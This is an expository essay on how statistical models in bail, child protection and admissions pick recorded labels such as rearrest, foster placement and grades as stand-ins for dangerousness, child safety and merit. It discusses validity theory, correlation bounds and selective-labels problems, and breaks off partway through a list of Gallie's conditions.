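# Constructs without a defensible prediction label: dangerousness, merit and child safety

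## Labels, constructs and the decisions at issue

Courts, child protection agencies, universities and employers use statistical models to help decide how to treat individual people. The models use records of past cases to estimate the chance that police will arrest a defendant again, that a child will enter foster care, or that an applicant will earn good grades. These models are common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which over 60 percent of the US population lived in places that used risk assessment tools in criminal cases.

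Institutions give reasons for their decisions that are broader than anything in their records. A judge may detain a defendant for being dangerous, and a university says that it admits students on merit. Social scientists call an idea like dangerousness or merit a construct, meaning that a decision depends on it but nobody can observe it directly. Because a model cannot learn from a construct, it learns to predict a label, which is a recorded outcome or sometimes a rating, and which computer scientists also call the target variable. Someone therefore has to operationalize the construct, which means stating which observations will count as a measure of it. A label that stands in for a construct but matches it only in part is a proxy. Much of the argument over these systems is about whether any label can properly stand for dangerousness, child safety or merit.

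### From past cases to a decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system, simple enough to work out by hand, that informs decisions about releasing US defendants before trial. Its developers used records of past cases. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) gives the number of cases as 1.5 million, from about 300 jurisdictions, while a later study, *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment*, gives 746,525. The records included features, which are facts available at the time of the decision, such as age and earlier convictions, as well as what happened after release. The developers tested hundreds of features and kept the nine that best predicted the outcomes.

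Those outcomes are the tool's three labels. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organization that now supports the tool, defines them. "Failure to appear" means that a person missed a pretrial hearing and the court responded with a warrant or something similar. "New criminal arrest" means any arrest during pretrial release, including one by citation or summons. "New violent criminal arrest" means an arrest for a violent offense in the same period.

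Fitting a model means choosing feature weights that bring its predictions as close as possible to the labels in the past cases. In the PSA the weights are whole-number points, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists in full. Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for a nonviolent offense. The defendant has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and one missed court date last year. The new-arrest scale gives 2 points for age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. A conversion table turns those 7 points into a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. A 23-year-old with the same record gets 5 points and a score of 4. On the failure-to-appear scale, the 21-year-old gets 4 points and a score of 4. On the violence scale, the 21-year-old gets 2 points, which is below the 4 needed for a "violence flag".

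A score affects a decision only once someone links it to an action. Each jurisdiction that adopts the PSA writes a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release, though judges can depart from it. Other decisions use a simple threshold. In the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) imagine a hiring committee that predicts each applicant's future performance reviews from college grades and an interview score, ranks the applicants, and sets the cutoff by the number of vacancies.

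The model is fitted to later arrests, not to danger. The 3 points for a pending charge reflect how strongly pending charges were associated with later arrests in the old records. If police in those years arrested some people more readily than others for the same conduct, the points reflect that too. This is why Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat the label as a special case among the things a developer has to measure. Bias in a feature may distort the result, but bias in the label is "guaranteed to bias the predictions" relative to the construct, because the model is fitted to the label.

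Whoever picks the label also decides what the institution will pursue, whatever its mission statement says. In the best-known case, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that a health system used to find patients for a program of extra care. The developers had used the cost of care as the label. Black patients' care cost less than that of equally sick white patients because of disparities in how people seek and receive care, so the algorithm underestimated how much Black patients would benefit from the program. Most accounts treat the label as an honest mistake about how to measure need. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a later chapter of the same textbook, raises the possibility that the health system may simply have wanted to cut costs. In that case the label matched the goal and the problem was the goal itself, though the model and its ranking of patients would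 be the same either way.

One argument for having to choose a label is that it makes an institution's aims explicit. An admissions committee that weighs essays, grades and hardship can argue for years about the weights without saying what it is trying to achieve. A predictive model shifts the argument to the choice of label, which outsiders can see. The same chapter cites a study of housing assistance by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens and rarely made their reasons explicit. An agency that had to name a prediction target could not have been so vague about its aims. The drawback is that the target must somehow cover every aim the institution has, and a college may want scholars, athletes, leaders and students in need.

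### Three decisions

Three decisions recur in the debate: whether to detain a defendant before trial, whether to investigate a family or remove a child, and whom to admit or hire. In each, the usual labels do not closely match the construct.

| Decision | Construct | What the law or policy is concerned with | Labels in common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain a defendant before trial | Dangerousness | The safety of other people and the community | Any new arrest during release; a new arrest for a violent offense |
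| Investigate a family or remove a child | Child safety | Whether a child is safe from abuse and neglect | Later placement in foster care |
| Admit a student or hire a worker | Merit | Achievement, character, promise; being a "good employee" | First-year grades; performance reviews; sales; past hiring decisions |

Under section 3142 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2011), a federal judge must order pretrial detention on finding that no conditions of release will reasonably assure the defendant's appearance and "the safety of any other person and the community". The judge must weigh the nature and seriousness of the danger, along with the evidence, the defendant's character, family ties, employment and other factors. State and local courts apply their own bail laws, but the purposes are similar. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) lists the well-being and safety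 of the community among the goals of pretrial decisions, and adds in brackets that this means to "minimize the likelihood of a person's rearrest". That gloss replaces the construct, safety, with a label, rearrest. A citation for a petty offense and an arrest for a serious assault both count as a new arrest, though only the assault bears much on anyone's safety. In 2016 the Laura and John Arnold Foundation called the label "new criminal activity". The current name, "new criminal arrest", is more accurate because the records showed arrests.

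Child protection starts with a report of suspected abuse or neglect. A worker decides whether to investigate, and a court may eventually remove the child from the home. Laws differ from place to place, but the concern throughout is the child's safety, which no database records directly. Agencies do record their own actions, so developers of screening models commonly use later placement in foster care as the label. Agencies and courts place children partly in response to danger and partly for other reasons. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, notes that critics have asked whether these tools simply flag families who have more contact with social services.

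Merit has no comparable statutory formula. Colleges tend to describe a holistic judgment of achievements, character and special circumstances. *Against Predictive Optimization* gives the example of using first-year grade average as the label for doing well at college. Admitting the applicants with the highest predicted grades would favor those who go on to take easy classes. Employers have more labels to choose from, but none is better. Performance reviews reflect managers' opinions, and sales figures reflect customers' preferences. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* considers using rarely being late as the label, and objects that if people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this puts them at a disadvantage even where they outperform colleagues in everything else. Some developers use past selections as the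 label instead of outcomes. St George's Medical School in London did so for admissions, and as Coston recounts, the resulting algorithm learned to screen out women and racial minorities.

### Recording, predicting and standing for

People who defend or attack a label often confuse three questions: whether the records are correct, whether the model predicts the label well, and whether the label represents the construct.

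Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan hold that a court can measure missed court dates directly and with perfect accuracy, whereas much crime goes unseen. This slightly overstates the accuracy of the PSA's measure, which counts a missed date only if the court also reacted to it. Two courts that differ in how readily they issue warrants would therefore record different rates for the same behavior, though better record-keeping can fix this.

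How well a model predicts its label is a separate, statistical matter. *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) reports on a local test of the tool. Failure to appear is the label with the cleaner record, but its scores had poor predictive validity and did not separate people at higher risk of missing court from people at lower risk. The new-arrest scores did better, with a rating of "fair". Both sets of scores worked better for white people than for Native American people.

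Neither result shows whether the label represents the construct. The construct in federal law is a serious risk that the defendant will flee. But court records can contain the same entry for a defendant who missed a hearing because their boss did not allow time off and for one who left the state to avoid prosecution. Even if the records had no errors and a model predicted them perfectly, it would give both defendants the same prediction. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions had a similar problem with benefit fraud, which depends on intent. According to Coston, the department's proxy for fraud was inaccuracies in claims, which included honest mistakes.

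Good test results can hide a mismatch between label and construct, since developers normally test a model against the same proxy it learned from. Tal (2023), writing about health care, argues that measured accuracy is too high when the label differs from the outcome as decision-makers define it. California law, as quoted by Sacramento County (2022), defines "validate" for a pretrial tool as measuring its accuracy and reliability in assessing, among other things, the risk to public safety from new offenses, and checking for bias by gender, race or ethnicity. Risk to public safety is not itself recorded, so a county has to test the tool against some recorded event, and the definition includes no separate step for asking whether that event was a good choice. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list the mismatch between target and construct among the recurring shortcomings of such systems. More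 data and better algorithms help less with this shortcoming than with the others.

### How data scientists choose a label in practice

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found that data scientists tended to start with the available data and work back to the construct, rather than start with the construct and collect data to measure it. They interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, between September and December 2023. Each described a past project and then worked through an invented one, such as predicting which patients would have high "medical acuity", first using a list of available outcomes and then using charts of how well a model could predict each. The sample was small, came from the researchers' own professional networks, and included nobody who worked for a court or a child protection agency, so the study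 is good evidence of how developers can choose labels but weak evidence of how often they choose them this way.

The participants mostly took the data they already had and looked for something in it that would serve. "Bricolage", the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand, is the authors' name for this. In judging a candidate label, the data scientists balanced five criteria:

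- validity, or whether it captures the concept they meant to measure
- predictive performance
- simplicity, for those who must maintain the model or have it explained to them
- portability to other schools, clinics or regions
- the resources it would take to obtain and maintain

Validity is one item on this list, and participants accepted flaws in it when the alternative was expensive or complicated. But several had a fixed cutoff for predictive performance. One would proceed with a project only if the model reached an AU-ROC of 0.7. (AU-ROC is the chance that a model ranks a random case that had the outcome above a random case that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Guerdan and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because accuracy is a single number, while validity requires judging several kinds of evidence. Whatever the cause, a candidate label that is easier to predict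 starts with an advantage over one that fits the construct better.

In one diabetes project, a researcher wanted to predict "health complications" and began with a cardiovascular outcome, which proved hard to predict. The researcher then switched to a measure of kidney function, which was strongly related to the biomarkers already in the data, and still called the construct "health complications". Predictions improved, but the kidney biomarkers among the features were nearly part of the new outcome's definition, so it was unclear whether the model had found anything. The project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the researcher would have worried more about this problem in a clinic.

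Besides swapping, data scientists used four other strategies. They borrowed labels from earlier projects, combined several outcomes into one, used an easily obtained outcome as a surrogate for one that was harder to obtain, and adjusted definitions case by case. Borrowing matters most for admissions. One participant, working on a model for a university, proposed predicting whether a student's college average would exceed 3.0 because other teams had used that label for similar purposes. A label can become standard this way without anyone having justified it.

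Guerdan and colleagues defend improvisation by practitioners, arguing that data are scarce and that working directly with them leads to good ideas that a plan drawn up in advance would miss. But they want teams to set a minimum standard for each criterion before starting, because in several projects they saw people lower their standard for validity to gain accuracy or simplicity. That seems a reasonable rule for the software that many of the participants were building. One participant, who worked on a mathematics tutoring platform, accepted an imperfect measure because the stakes were low, and said that university admissions might call for a stricter standard.

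Only one of the fifteen described giving up on a project because of such a flaw. The project aimed to flag patients in a general clinic who might have celiac disease, and an early model predicted test results with good accuracy. But doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, so the labels came from a different group than the patients the model would screen. The data scientist noticed this because of a personal interest in biostatistics. The team found no feasible workaround and dropped the project, even though it had strong support and was far along.

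## What makes a label defensible

The team that gave up on flagging celiac disease had an accurate model but rejected its label, so they were judging the label by something other than accuracy. A label is defensible if a decision-maker can give the people affected good reasons to believe that predicting it serves the decision's stated purpose. For example, a court that detains someone because they scored high for risk of a new arrest would have to explain to them why a likely arrest, perhaps for a petty offense, makes them unsafe to release.

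Accurate predictions of arrest do not supply that explanation. Neither does reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements agree, though a decision is hard to defend without it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) retells the case of Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years of experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Firing a teacher over such an unstable score would be hard to defend. But a model that gave him a 6 every year would be perfectly reliable and could still be wrong about how well he teaches.

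A label can also be lawful without being defensible. The federal statute on pretrial detention gives safety as a purpose but names no outcome for a model to predict, so a court that obeys it still needs its own reasons for choosing one. The most obvious reason is that the label measures the construct. Psychologists call this construct validity and have never agreed on what it requires.

### Four accounts of validity

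One way to validate a test is to correlate its scores with a criterion, an outcome that the tester already cares about. An employer may not care whether applicants can arrange blocks, but will use a block test if it predicts good work. For a predictive model, the criterion is usually the label. The method works only if everyone accepts the criterion as an adequate definition of what they want to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses what to do when no such criterion exists.

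They proposed looking at many relations instead of one. In their view, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws, often only statistical, that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. In their invented example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Of the two explanations, only anxiety fits all of these results.

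On this view, a construct does not have to exist apart from a theory, as long as the theory makes predictions that observations could contradict. Dangerousness could qualify if the people who use the word agree on what dangerous people tend to do. Agreement is the harder requirement. Cronbach and Meehl hold that public validation is impossible unless users accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that a test detects repressed hostility will persuade only the second that it measures aggressiveness. Similarly, if two deans mean different things by merit, no study of first-year grades could satisfy both.

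Cronbach and Meehl allow people to start from a rough criterion and improve on it. The idea of temperature began with how hot things feel. Thermometers mostly agreed with touch but gave more regular results, such as stable melting points, and eventually physicists stopped treating touch as the standard. Thermometers gained acceptance because their readings fit into a growing body of physical laws. A label for dangerousness would need comparable support before a defender of rearrest could reasonably hope for research to refine that measure in the same way.

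*Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), by Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, treated the adequacy of a measure as a scientific question and the appropriateness of its use as an ethical one. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* brought both under a single concept of validity, which covers what scores mean, what values they imply and how their use affects society. This matters for a construct that exists only because institutions define it. A college that treats high grades as merit tells the applicants it rejects that they have less merit, and on Messick's account it has to justify that message as well as the statistics.

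Kane, another theorist of testing, treats validation as the evaluation of an argument. Anyone proposing to use a score sets out each inference from the original observations to the final decision, and the assumptions behind it. The use is valid if the argument is clear and the evidence supports it. For a pretrial tool, the argument would run from court records to a score, from the score to a chance of arrest, from the chance of arrest to danger, and from danger to detention. Statistical tests of the tool usually cover only the step from score to arrest. Kane accepts a construct that exists only by definition, as long as the definition is clear and the rest of the argument holds. *Whose consensus is it anyway?*, a commentary on definitions of this type, notes that an interpretation of a score can be justifiable without involving measurement.

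*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a stricter condition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer qualifies because heat makes mercury expand. If merit is only a name for whatever mix of grades, character and promise a college chooses to reward, then it does not cause anyone's grades, and no label can measure it, however high the correlation. Dangerousness is more likely to meet the condition, because a person's readiness to use violence may well exist and cause some of their arrests, though police patrols cause some too. Researchers often don't ask what causes their measurements. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes studies of text that take a convenient measure of the distance between documents and rename it novelty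 or creativity.

The main dispute today is over whether validity should include how a test is used. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, separate three questions: whether a test measures what its makers intend, what evidence there is for that, and whether using the test is right. They argue that no single judgment can combine the answers, because good measurement cannot make up for an unjust use, nor a good cause for bad measurement. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, also holds that one concept cannot cover both what scores mean and how they are used. Shepard (2016) disagrees, arguing that people always design tests for a purpose, so researchers should evaluate them for particular uses.

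Shepard's point is especially strong for prediction labels, since people treat an arrest record as a measure of dangerousness only when a decision calls for one. But Borsboom and Wijsen are right that a strong answer to one question does not make up for a weak answer to another. Defensibility is closest to Kane's account, with that warning added. A court needs to say which harms it means by dangerousness, show that the label tracks them, and show separately that acting on the prediction is acceptable. It does not need to prove that dangerousness exists as a trait in the defendant.

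### Rearrest under seven kinds of validity

Jacobs and Wallach draw on several of these traditions to list checks that developers can apply to a measure, covering one kind of reliability and seven kinds of validity. One of their examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Suppose a court treats this label as a measure of risk to the public.

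A measure has test-retest reliability if it stays the same when the construct has not changed. The reliability of rearrest is doubtful. If a person behaves the same way for four years, but police patrol the neighborhood heavily only in the last two, the records for the first two years and the last two may differ. Jacobs and Wallach leave out agreement among raters, which matters more when experts supply the label.

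A measure has face validity if its results look plausible. Rearrest passes this test, since a person with three robbery arrests looks like a greater risk than a person with none. The test is subjective and easy to pass, but a measure that fails it is unlikely to pass the others.

Content validity means that the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else, and it has three parts:

- The first is to state which understanding of the construct is in use if people dispute it. A court would have to say whether "risk to the public" includes theft and drug dealing or only violence.
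- Substantive validity requires the right ingredients. Rearrest takes in false arrests and minor offenses, and leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest.
- Structural validity requires that the ingredients combine in the right way. A yes-or-no label gives one arrest the same value as four, which almost nobody would accept as a scale of danger.

Convergent validity means agreement with already validated measures of the same construct. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with scores from other tools that rely on arrests, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that this gives false comfort because the tools share the same flaw. Reconviction is not a much better comparison, since a conviction normally follows an arrest. A more informative comparison would use a source that does not depend on the police, such as people's own reports of their offending.

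Discriminant validity, by contrast, means that a measure should correlate with measures of other constructs only as far as the constructs themselves are related. The usual concern is correlation with race. In the health-care case, where the label was the cost of care, only 18 percent of the patients whom the algorithm selected for extra help were Black, although Black Americans are in worse health on average. That mismatch suggested that the label was capturing access to care. Rearrest, similarly, may capture how closely police watch a person.

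A measure has predictive validity if it predicts other things that the construct should predict and that weren't used to build the measure. This is easy to confuse with a model's accuracy. Researchers found the flaw in the health-care label by checking whether Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were equally sick. An equivalent check for rearrest would be whether people with the same arrest record later injure others at the same rate, regardless of neighborhood.

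Hypothesis validity is similar, and some traditions merge the two. The measure should agree with what people have good reason to believe about the construct. If people become less dangerous as they get older, rearrest rates should fall with age. Such a fall would only weakly support rearrest as a measure of dangerousness, because police may also pay less attention to older people.

Messick's concept of consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the measure. Jacobs and Wallach cite the finding that COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. They conclude that a tool that relies on arrests "can only exacerbate racist policing practices". That conclusion goes further than their evidence, since the effect depends on how judges use the scores and what the same judges would have done without them. Still, a court that detains people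 based on arrests lets past policing affect their lives further, and it would have to defend that.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and give no formula for combining the checks into a verdict. Without new data, we can establish that rearrest has face validity but clear gaps in content validity. A defender might reply that an imperfect label is good enough if the model predicts it well.

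### How far a good prediction carries over

The reply depends on correlations carrying over from one variable to the next, which they do only loosely. Suppose that a risk score correlates 0.6 with rearrest and that rearrest correlates 0.6 with danger to the public. The score's correlation with danger could then be anywhere from −0.28 to 1, and need not be the product of the two, 0.36.

To see why, put the score, the label and the construct on scales with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score then equals 0.6 times the label plus 0.8 times a remainder, meaning whatever in the score has no correlation with the label. (The 0.8 makes the variances add up, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.) Danger also equals 0.6 times the label plus 0.8 times a remainder of its own. Multiplying out, the correlation between score and danger is 0.36 plus 0.64 times the correlation between the two remainders. Nothing in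 the data on scores and arrests fixes that last correlation, which can be anything from −1 to 1. In general, if r₁ is the correlation between score and label and r₂ the correlation between label and construct, the limits are:

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

The answer is 0.36 only if the remainders are uncorrelated, meaning that the score carries no further linear information about danger once the label is known. This assumption can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose a score counts past arrests for minor offenses, and people in heavily policed areas have many of these arrests but are less dangerous than their rearrests suggest. Then the remainders are negatively correlated and the true figure is below 0.36. If the score instead reflects a history of violence at home that victims rarely report, it may pick up danger that arrests miss, which would put the true figure above 0.36.

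| Score with label (r₁) | Label with construct (r₂) | Possible range for score with construct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.28 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 to 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.19 to 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 exactly |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 to 1 |

A more accurate model of the same label narrows the range from both ends. A model that predicts the label perfectly measures the construct exactly as well as the label does, which may be worse than a less accurate model that happens to capture more of the construct. The score is certain to correlate positively with the construct only if r₁² and r₂² add up to more than 1, and two correlations of 0.7 give only 0.98.

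Cronbach and Meehl faced the same difficulty in estimating how much of a test reflects a construct. They imagined a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which they took to be irrelevant to creativity. Squaring that figure shows that at least 16 percent of the test's variance is irrelevant, so at most 84 percent reflects creativity. The test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, which suggests a minimum of 36 percent. They called that minimum tentative because the test might overlap with the part of the laboratory problem that has nothing to do with creativity. The problem is worse for rearrest, because danger can't be observed directly. Nobody can calculate r₂, so any figure a court uses for it rests on argument.

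### Testing for the wrong target

One kind of validity does allow a partial test without any estimate of r₂. Coston developed a statistical procedure to check discriminant validity by comparing recorded outcomes with one another. The analyst names one or more "permissible" outcomes, which are reasonable stand-ins for the construct, and an "impermissible" one, such as race, that the algorithm should not be predicting. The procedure then has three steps:

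1. Convert the algorithm's scores into probabilities for each outcome separately, using cases set aside for this purpose.
2. For each person, calculate the loss for each outcome, which is larger the further the probability was from the truth.
3. Test whether the losses are reliably higher for the impermissible outcome than for the permissible ones.

The algorithm passes only when the data would be very unlikely if it predicted the impermissible outcome as well as the permissible one. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

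Coston first tried this on records of US law students. The model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, because for 91 percent of students it predicted race better than any of the three permissible outcomes. A version that Coston trained to hide race also failed.

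The other trial used COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with rearrest within two years as the permissible outcome. The scores failed the age test because they did not predict rearrest significantly better than they predicted being under 25, so they may do little more than pick out young defendants. They narrowly missed the threshold on the race test. The p-value, the probability of so large a difference if the scores predicted race just as well as they predicted rearrest, was 0.0255, and the threshold after correcting for two tests was 0.025. The appendix lists the same comparison as a pass, so this result is best treated as unresolved.

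The failures are weaker evidence than they look, because a model's loss tends to be lower when nearly everyone has the same outcome. About 93 percent of the law students were white, so a model with no information could give every student a 93 percent chance of being white and have a small loss for nearly all of them. For above-median grades, it could only give every student a 50 percent chance. Coston recalibrates the scores partly to remove such effects, but a further test in the appendix suggests that they remain. In that test, the impermissible outcome was being in the top income category, which covered about 8 percent of students. The model could hardly identify them, with an AU-ROC of 0.54 against 0.65 for grades. Yet it failed the test, because its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92 percent of cases.

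The AU-ROC results give better support for the concern about race in the law school model. AU-ROC does not depend on how common an outcome is, and the model's was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for first-year grades, which it was trained to predict. These figures still need some caution because the data set is missing records, particularly for non-white applicants. In the Florida data, AU-ROC was almost the same for rearrest (0.70) and for being under 25 (0.69).

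Passing the test would show only that the algorithm predicts a permissible outcome better than one impermissible outcome, both chosen by the analyst, which would not make the label valid. A score could predict rearrest far better than it predicts race or age even if rearrest were a poor guide to danger. Coston acknowledges this and disclaims support for building models on rearrest. A score could also pass the test against race and age while mainly predicting something that no data set contains, such as how often police drive down a defendant's street. Coston calls the test necessary but not sufficient. Given the result for family income, even "necessary" seems too strong, since a sound model could fail merely because the impermissible outcome was rare.

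## Why some constructs may have no defensible label

Statistical tests can expose a bad label, but a label that passes them may still be a poor guide to dangerousness or merit. If every label so far has serious flaws, perhaps nobody has found the right one yet, or perhaps there is none to find. The argument that there is none runs as follows:

1. An institution bases a decision on a construct, such as dangerousness.
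2. A label is defensible only if the institution can give the people affected good reasons to accept it as standing for that construct.
3. For some constructs, every available label fails this test.
4. So no prediction of those constructs can justify a decision.

The opening premise is easy to accept for bail, because a judge who detains a defendant as dangerous is acting on a belief about the future. It is less clear for merit. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, held that words of praise only seem to be predictions. If we call someone wise, we expect wise behavior from them, but we use the word because they meet a standard. A poet is good because of the poems they have already written, whether or not they write more. On that view, a college that admits students for what they have achieved isn't predicting anything, and a forecast of their grades is irrelevant. But colleges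 also look for promise, which concerns the future, so the premise holds for part of what they do.

What counts as a good reason determines how demanding the next premise is. If a good reason has to persuade everyone, hardly any label would pass, but most of the reasons that judges and admissions officers give now would fail too. Gallie suggests a more workable standard. He argues that in a long dispute, one side's evidence can have force even for people it does not convert, and can justify someone who is wavering in changing sides. A label could meet that standard if people who understand the construct differently can see why a sensible institution chose it.

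Institutions owe such reasons because they have power over the people they measure. Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) make this case for research on well-being in *Democratising Measurement*. Any measure of well-being involves a judgment about what is good for people, and governments may use it to rearrange people's lives, so researchers should take those people's values into account. The case is stronger for a court, which can jail the people it classifies.

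Even if all the premises are true, the argument rules out only the use of a score as a prediction of dangerousness. A court could still predict missed hearings, describe the prediction as exactly that, and defend acting on it because missed hearings matter in themselves. The argument also does not show that judges should decide without a model, since a judge who calls a defendant dangerous relies on the same disputed idea. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that every available label fails.

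### Sorting the failures

Labels fail for different reasons, and better information would cure some of the failures. Three questions help to tell them apart:

- Would a complete record of everything that happened fix the label?
- If not, would it help to know the counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened to the same people under the other decision?
- If neither would help, do people disagree about what the construct means, or about how much its parts should count?

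| Why the label fails | Would a complete record fix it? | Would counterfactual outcomes fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Police never learn of an assault | Yes | Not needed |
| Doctors test only the patients who look ill | Yes | Not needed |
| A judge detains a defendant, so nobody sees how they would have behaved on release | No | Yes |
| An agency removes a child, so nobody sees what would have happened at home | No | Yes |
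| Two deans disagree about whether overcoming hardship adds to merit | No | No |

For both the untested patients and the detained defendant, an institution's own decision determined whose outcomes it recorded. An untested patient still either has celiac disease or does not, and a doctor could find out. But a defendant who spent three months in jail was not on release during that time, so there was no conduct on release that a better record could have captured.

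Only the deans' disagreement is a failure in principle, because no information would settle it. The others result from missing knowledge, but they can be just as serious for the person concerned. A court has to decide with the records it has, and if none of its labels is good enough, the defendant has the same complaint whatever the cause. The remedy does depend on the cause. An agency can sensibly pay for better data on unreported violence, but surveying students would not settle whether hardship counts as merit.

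### Outcomes that never happened

Computer scientists use the term selective labels for outcomes recorded only for people who received a particular decision. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) gives a simple formal version. Let D be 1 if the judge releases a defendant and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if police rearrest the defendant and 0 if they do not. The records show Y only when D is 1.

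Suppose that 1,000 defendants come before a court. The judges detain 300 and release 700, and police later rearrest 70 of the 700. A developer who looks only at the released defendants will report a rearrest rate of 10 percent. But what would the rate have been if the judges had released everyone? If police would have rearrested none of the 300, it is 70 in 1,000, or 7 percent. If they would have rearrested all 300, it is 370 in 1,000, or 37 percent. The records fit every figure in between. With u for the unknown rate among the detained defendants, the overall rate is:

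0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × u = 0.07 + 0.3u

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the range is as wide as the share of people detained, here 30 percentage points. Records on more defendants would not narrow the range if judges kept detaining the same share. The economist Charles Manski introduced bounds of this type in 1990.

Narrowing the range requires assumptions. A mild one is that judges have some skill at spotting risk, so the detained defendants would have been rearrested at least as often as those released, 10 percent of whom were. That adds at least 30 rearrests to the 70, and the range becomes 10 to 37 percent.

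A much stronger assumption is that judges know nothing relevant that the records leave out. Detained defendants, if released, would then be rearrested at the same rate as released defendants with the same recorded features. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 defendants have no earlier conviction. Judges release 500 of them, and police rearrest 30, or 6 percent. Of the 400 with an earlier conviction, judges release 200, and police rearrest 40, or 20 percent. Applying 6 percent to all 600 and 20 percent to all 400 gives 36 plus 80 rearrests, for a single overall estimate of 11.6 percent.

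Statisticians call this assumption "conditional missing at random". It must be paired with a second assumption, overlap, which means that judges release at least some people of every recorded type. If they detain everyone with a certain kind of charge, there are no released defendants to compare them with. The first assumption is doubtful in a courtroom, because judges hear from lawyers and see defendants in person. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates under these two assumptions, but gives only a range where a judge may have seen more than the data contain.

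Differences between judges can also help narrow the range of possible rates, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains. Suppose that a court randomly assigns 500 of the 1,000 cases to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 450 people, and police rearrest 54 of them. The strict judge releases 250, and police rearrest 16. By the same arithmetic as before, the lenient judge's cases put the rate between 10.8 and 20.8 percent, and the strict judge's put it between 3.2 and 53.2 percent. Because assignment was random, both groups should have about the same underlying rate, so it must lie between 10.8 and 20.8 percent. This works only if the judges affect rearrest solely by releasing or detaining people. If the lenient judge also sends people to drug treatment, the comparison is no longer valid.

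The problem affects testing as well as training. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve. If a model recommends releasing 100 people whom judges detained, the court's records cannot show whether the recommendation was sound.

A rearrest model needs one missing outcome for each detained person, but other decisions depend on the difference between two outcomes. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an umbrella and a drug. Taking an umbrella does not change whether it rains, so a forecast of rain is all you need. A doctor has to know how the patient would do with the drug and without it, but can observe only one of these. Liu and colleagues also describe a US program that required unemployed people to attend job services if a model expected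 them to draw benefits for a long time. The model predicted time on benefits better than earlier models had, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much people gained from the program. If the program's purpose was to help those who would gain most, time on benefits was the wrong label, even if the records were accurate.

Experiments can partly solve this problem by estimating the average difference between the two outcomes for people with similar records, though they can't reveal both outcomes for one person. But Liu and colleagues note that an agency may have moral reasons to help the worst-off first, even if others would gain more. An experiment could show what each policy would achieve, but not which one the agency should prefer.

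### Disagreement that remains

Gallie explains why such disputes persist by first imagining a championship in a game like skittles. Each team has its own style, with one bowling for speed, another for direction, and others for swerve or spin. The game has no points or judges, and the champions are the team that plays best. Every team's supporters say their team plays best, and they can all point to real strengths. Gallie adds that a quantitative system for awarding this title would be difficult, if not impossible, to run.

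He calls a concept like this essentially contested and gives seven conditions for it:

- It credits someone with a valued achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
- People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders.
- What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways that nobody can foresee.
- Those who use the concept know that others dispute their use of it and have some appreciation of the others' criteria.
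- Everyone's use goes back to an exemplar, an original model that all sides accept.
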